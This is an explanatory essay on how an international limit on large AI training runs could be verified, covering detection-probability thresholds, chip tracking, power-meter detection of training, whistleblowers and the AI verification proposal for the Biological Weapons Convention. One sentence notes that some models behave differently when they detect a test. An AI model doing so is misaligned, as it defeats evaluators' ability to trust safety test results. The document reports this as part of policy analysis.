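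According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors would have to confirm that declared training runs were as described, that known data centres did no other large training, and that nobody had hidden a data centre or a scattered collection of chips. Success on one of these checks helps little if another fails, because a government that wants to cheat will do it where nobody checks.

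### How likely detection has to be

Inspectors would not need to catch every breach. Suppose each state gets a payoff of 4 if both keep the limit. A state that cheats undetected gets 5, but if the other catches it, both build and each gets 2. With these payoffs, no amount of trust made restraint worthwhile in the earlier example of two states deciding whether to build.

Detection changes that. If the other country keeps the limit until it catches a breach, which it does with probability *d*, a cheater can expect 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or 5 − 3*d*, which is less than 4 when *d* is above 1/3. Three independent methods that each caught only 15 per cent of cheats would together catch about 39 per cent, which is above that threshold.

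How quickly cheating is detected also matters. If the cheater finishes a better model before the other country finds out, its payoff from being caught might be 3 instead of 2, and the threshold would rise to 1/2.

False alarms also raise the detection threshold. Suppose monitors wrongly accuse an honest country with probability *f*, and the other country responds as it would to a real breach. Keeping the limit is then worth 4 − 2*f*, which is better than cheating only when *d* is above (1 + 2*f*)/3. If *f* is 10 per cent, the threshold is 40 per cent. If monitors accuse honest and cheating countries equally often, no detection rate is high enough, because keeping the limit doesn't make a country less likely to be accused.

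Governments could limit the damage by investigating an alarm before they retaliate. If investigators cleared nine out of ten wrongly accused countries and no guilty ones, *f* would fall from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, and the threshold would fall to 34 per cent.

No single method covers every kind of cheating, so most proposals combine several.

| Method | What it could catch | What a rival learns | Does it work today? |
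|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring data centres and chips | Little alone, but others can disprove a false list | Where a country's computing power is, and how much it has | Yes, if governments agree |
| Satellites, power use and supply records | Large hidden sites and missing chips | Who buys chips, if companies open their records | Mostly, for large sites |
| Site inspections | Extra chips, or meters that someone has moved | Layout, equipment and security | Yes, with consent and trained staff |
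| Checks on computation | Hidden or oversized training at a known site | From a power meter's rhythm to a company's code, depending on the method | No, it needs research |
| Whistleblowers | Any breach that employees know about | Whatever the employee discloses | Yes, but protecting them is difficult |

### Finding the chips

Each government would first list its large data centres and the chips in them. A government that left out a site would risk someone finding it, and the omission would be a breach whatever the chips were used for.

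Governments can already use public sources to check part of such a list. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, used permits, company documents and satellite images to find sites holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). It also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. The remaining 4.5 million chips would fill 45 sites of 100,000 chips each. Most of these chips are probably in data centres that nobody is hiding, and intelligence agencies can see more than Epoch AI can. But a government could not rule out a secret site from public evidence alone.

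Smaller sites are harder to find. A site with 100,000 H100s would draw roughly 130 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes, and would need cooling equipment visible from above. A site with 10,000 would draw about 13 megawatts. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325, so analysts would have to tell this one apart from hundreds of others. A site with 1,000 chips would be harder still to find but would matter little under this limit unless many such sites worked together.

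*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers the possibility that a state could hide its chips in a data center on the seabed. It notes that nobody had seriously studied whether other states could detect such a site, and that nobody knew whether one could be large enough to train an advanced model.

Governments could also use supply records to follow each of the most advanced AI chips from the factory to its owner, because a few factories, most of them in Taiwan, make nearly all of them. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that if no chip could leave monitored channels, governments would have to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began. That condition would be hard to meet, because smugglers have already taken American chips to China, and China would have to open its own factories to the same monitoring.

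Inspectors could then visit declared sites, count the chips and check their serial numbers against the list. The International Atomic Energy Agency does similar work at nuclear plants, using seals and cameras to monitor material between visits. Inspecting a data centre would need little new technology, but a correct count would show only that the chips were there.

### Checking what the chips computed

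Companies use the same chips to train models and to run finished ones for customers, which is called inference. A government could therefore declare that a site is for inference and secretly train a model there.

AI chips could record the computations they run. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually give the most precise evidence, and some of the necessary security features are already common. But the country that designs the chips could build in a hidden way to control or spy on them. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in a chip it made for China, which Nvidia denied. Companies might also have to replace millions of older chips. Devices that intercept the data passing between chips would avoid the need for replacement, but nobody has built and tested ones that both countries could trust.

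Inspectors could check a company's computing work by repeating some of it. Under the procedure in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a company keeps a register of what its chips did. Inspectors pick entries and rerun those computations in a data centre that both countries trust. If the results match, the company did that work. Sampling makes this practical. If 5 per cent of the entries were false, repeating 60 random ones would find at least one false entry about 95 per cent of the time.

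Repeating the work listed in a company's register can't reveal work the company left out. To detect that, inspectors would need an independent estimate of the total work the chips did, most likely from a power meter.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, show how such a meter could detect training from a rhythm in power use. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the whole building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Inference is much less regular. Because the training rhythm drifts, they adapted a method that sonar operators and astronomers use to track a drifting signal. In simulated five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs and raised a false alarm in 1 per cent of recordings without training. The meter needed only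 two readings a second.

With a 1 per cent error rate, testing each of the day's 288 five-minute periods would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest data centre. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence over a whole day and set the test to wrongly flag about one honest site in 1,000. They also tried eight ways of disguising training. The most effective left 13 per cent of runs undetected after a day, but nearly doubled the computation needed to reach the same result. The month-long run would then take almost two months, giving inspectors and informants more time to discover it. However, they measured this increase only on a very small model.

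The data also came from a model of a data centre. Some innocent work, such as processing large batches of requests overnight, has a similar pattern to training. The biggest weakness for this treaty is that the meter can detect training but can't reliably measure the size of a run. If the treaty allowed runs below 10^26 operations, a company could admit that it was training a model but lie about the run's size.

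Tests on real chips have been smaller. Two earlier studies that Kimpson and colleagues describe distinguished training from other work with 97 and 98.2 per cent accuracy. One used a probe around a chip's power cables and the other used the chip's own sensors. Both were less accurate against some attempts to disguise training, and in the second study detection fell as low as 43 per cent.

A detector trained to recognise known tricks may miss a new one. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead trained a detector only on permitted work, so that it would flag anything else. He recorded the current of a single Nvidia H200 for 23.4 hours. The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training, including disguised training it had not been trained on. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared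 work, typically in three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

This is the most impressive result so far, but it covers only one chip, not a data centre. If the false-alarm rate were the same across 100,000 chips, inspectors would face more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. They could instead monitor a sample of chips and ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would set off many at once, but nobody has tested this approach.

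The detector also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. When the recording left out idle periods, the alarm sounded almost constantly while the chip was idle, so inspectors could tell something was wrong. But when Kimpson mixed some training into the recording, the detector could miss hidden training without raising any alarm. Inspectors can test for this by running known training themselves, but that exposes only some of the failures.

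### The people who would know

A large training run needs engineers, electricians, managers and accountants. If 500 people knew about a breach and each had a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 39 per cent, above the threshold of 1/3. With 50 people it would be only 5 per cent. These numbers are invented, and a government would choose its most loyal staff for secret work, but the example shows why a large project is hard to keep secret.

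Whistleblowing can be very dangerous. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, told a British newspaper about Israel's nuclear weapons programme. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. A treaty could give employees a confidential way to reach inspectors and promise asylum to them and their families. These measures would still do little for an engineer whose government monitors citizens' phones and can stop them at the border.

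Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but are unsure how well they would work. They say the same of interviews with staff, in which inspectors would look for inconsistent answers. Informants may lie or be mistaken, so their reports are better treated as reasons to inspect than as proof.

Governments also already have their own spies and intercepted messages, which they can use to look for breaches without the other state's consent. But an agency that finds a breach this way may not be able to show its evidence to other countries without losing the source.

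### When inspection helps the rival

An inspection is useful only if the inspectors learn something, but the inspected country can't be sure how its rival will use what they learn. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a country's arming to show that it is complying, but not so much that it threatens the country's security, and sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

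The payoffs above can illustrate the problem, although Coe and Vaynman use a fuller model. Suppose inspections with detection rate *d* expose secrets of a country that lower its payoff by 3*d*. Keeping the limit is then worth 4 − 3*d*. A country prefers this to both sides building, which is worth 2, as long as *d* is below 2/3. Deterring cheating still requires *d* above 1/3, so any detection rate between the two would work. If the loss is 8*d* instead, the agreement is worth having only when *d* is below 1/4, which is too low to deter cheating.

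Inspections can be used for spying. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. A government that remembers this will wonder whether inspectors checking an AI agreement would also pass information to foreign intelligence agencies.

Showing a finished AI model to inspectors carries a greater risk of theft than showing them a missile, because the model is a file that can be copied in full. The training code and data are also valuable. A Chinese company might fear losing years of work to an American rival even if neither country's military learned anything, and American companies have the same fear about China.

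One technical reply is to tell inspectors only the result of a check. In the scheme for repeating computations, the trusted data centre would report only whether the work matched the register. It would still need access to the company's code, so both countries would have to believe that nobody could extract the code from the building or alter the result. They might need new hardware to be sure of this, and each side would also suspect any equipment the other had supplied.

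Power meters require less access. A meter at the edge of a site shows how much power the site uses and how that use varies over time, without revealing the model. The method from Kimpson and colleagues needs only a slow meter, but it leaves the size of a run uncertain. More exact methods generally need more access, so the technical replies ease the trade-off without removing it. Baker and colleagues outline plausible solutions to every difficulty they identify, but say that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

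Vaynman argues in a later book that political change can make rivals accept monitoring they used to refuse. When leaders change or unrest makes the future uncertain, countries that expect to be deceived may risk an agreement with intensive inspections. The 1987 missile treaty, signed two years after Mikhail Gorbachev took power, is consistent with this. American policy on AI also changed with the presidency in 2025, but agreement became less likely.

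### Why weapons software is harder to check

A limit on large-scale training is easier to check than a limit on weapons software, which can be very small. A program that recognises tanks can run on a chip the size of a fingernail, and engineers can train it on a few computers that no satellite would notice. They can also copy it to thousands of drones in an afternoon.

Much military AI software also has civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a general dilemma with such technology, in which states want to restrain military competition without limiting valuable civilian uses. A program that follows a person through a crowd could help a rescue team or guide a weapon. Inspectors who found it on a drone would have to know how the army meant to use it.

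Suppose two countries agree that a person must approve every drone strike. As with the pledge on human control of nuclear weapons, either army could change the software after the inspectors left, and continuous access would show a rival how to jam or deceive the drones. There may therefore be no form of inspection that is thorough enough to verify the agreement and still safe enough for both countries to accept.

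Records of past strikes would be somewhat easier to share. An army could keep a hard-to-alter record of each approval and share it with investigators if someone alleged a breach. But the record would not show whether a soldier had checked the target before approving the strike.

### How a fixed limit loses its force

Even a perfectly verified limit of 10^26 operations per training run would restrain AI less each year, because engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a training run within the limit could produce a model that would have needed 8 × 10^26 operations when the agreement began. Companies can also improve a finished model by letting it work longer on each question, which a limit on training doesn't restrict.

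Governments could lower the limit to keep up, but then inspectors would have to find smaller sites. If chips also do twice as much work per unit of power every two years, a run that took 130 megawatts at the start would take about 2 megawatts four years later. Inspectors could miss a site of that size. A limit on computation is therefore most useful for gaining a few years, unless methods of finding small sites improve as quickly as the models do.

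Frequent revision would at least keep the limit from becoming meaningless without anyone noticing. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, lets its parties tighten existing limits by a two-thirds majority if they can't reach consensus, and the change binds all of them. The United States and China would be unlikely to accept such a rule for AI.

A treaty could also regulate what a model can do, for example by requiring companies to test whether a model makes it easier to develop biological weapons and, if it does, to fix the problem before release. Such a rule wouldn't go out of date so quickly, but inspectors would need access to the model, and some models already behave differently when they detect a test. Baker and colleagues caution that inspectors can confirm a test score without knowing whether a good score makes anyone safer.

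### AI as the inspector

President Trump proposed using AI to check compliance with a different agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention. On 23 September 2025 he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The convention has no verification system. Governments negotiated one during the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it thought inspections would endanger trade secrets and its defence research.

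The proposal was therefore a surprising change of policy. The Bulgarian newspaper Trud reported that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, praised it and suggested writing it into international agreements. In October the United States (2025) told the Assembly's First Committee that it wanted "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools" for enforcement, verification and implementation. This was already less specific than a single system.

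The United States never provided the details. It submitted no working paper on the idea when the parties met in Geneva that December, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a sceptical account by a long-standing observer of the convention's meetings. Instead, it held a lunchtime event. The flyer, the United States' *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said that AI could help governments fill in their declarations, flag worrying research and screen orders for DNA, and that it might "possibly support eventual verification measures". Russia blocked the agenda of the parties' formal meeting the same day, despite Peskov's earlier praise.

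DiNanno's suggestions were modest but sensible. Software could compare a country's declarations with its scientific papers and equipment purchases much faster than a few officials could. It would still depend on the information governments provided, and a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. If the software flagged a laboratory, inspectors would need the right to visit it. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI can improve how the convention's parties collect and interpret information but can't create a verification regime they have not agreed to.

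A shared system would also need an owner. CBW Events, which publishes daily reports on the convention's meetings, noted that Trump's words implied a common system and that this would raise several questions, including who would choose the data the AI learned from. Russia would probably not trust a system that American officials had trained, nor would the United States be likely to let Russia train it.

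The Trump administration also had few people to develop the idea. About 30 biosecurity specialists worked in the White House at the end of Biden's term, but at times under Trump nobody there worked only on biosecurity, according to UNN's *The Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological*, which relays a Washington Post article.

By August 2026 the convention's working group was negotiating ordinary text again. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) does not mention the American system, although the group's chair spoke about using AI to design new viruses. The United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. Delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, but any country could still block all of it. If they adopted it at their last session, planned for 7 to 11 December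 2026, they would decide to set up one body for scientific advice and another for international cooperation, but on verification they would create only another group to discuss possible measures.
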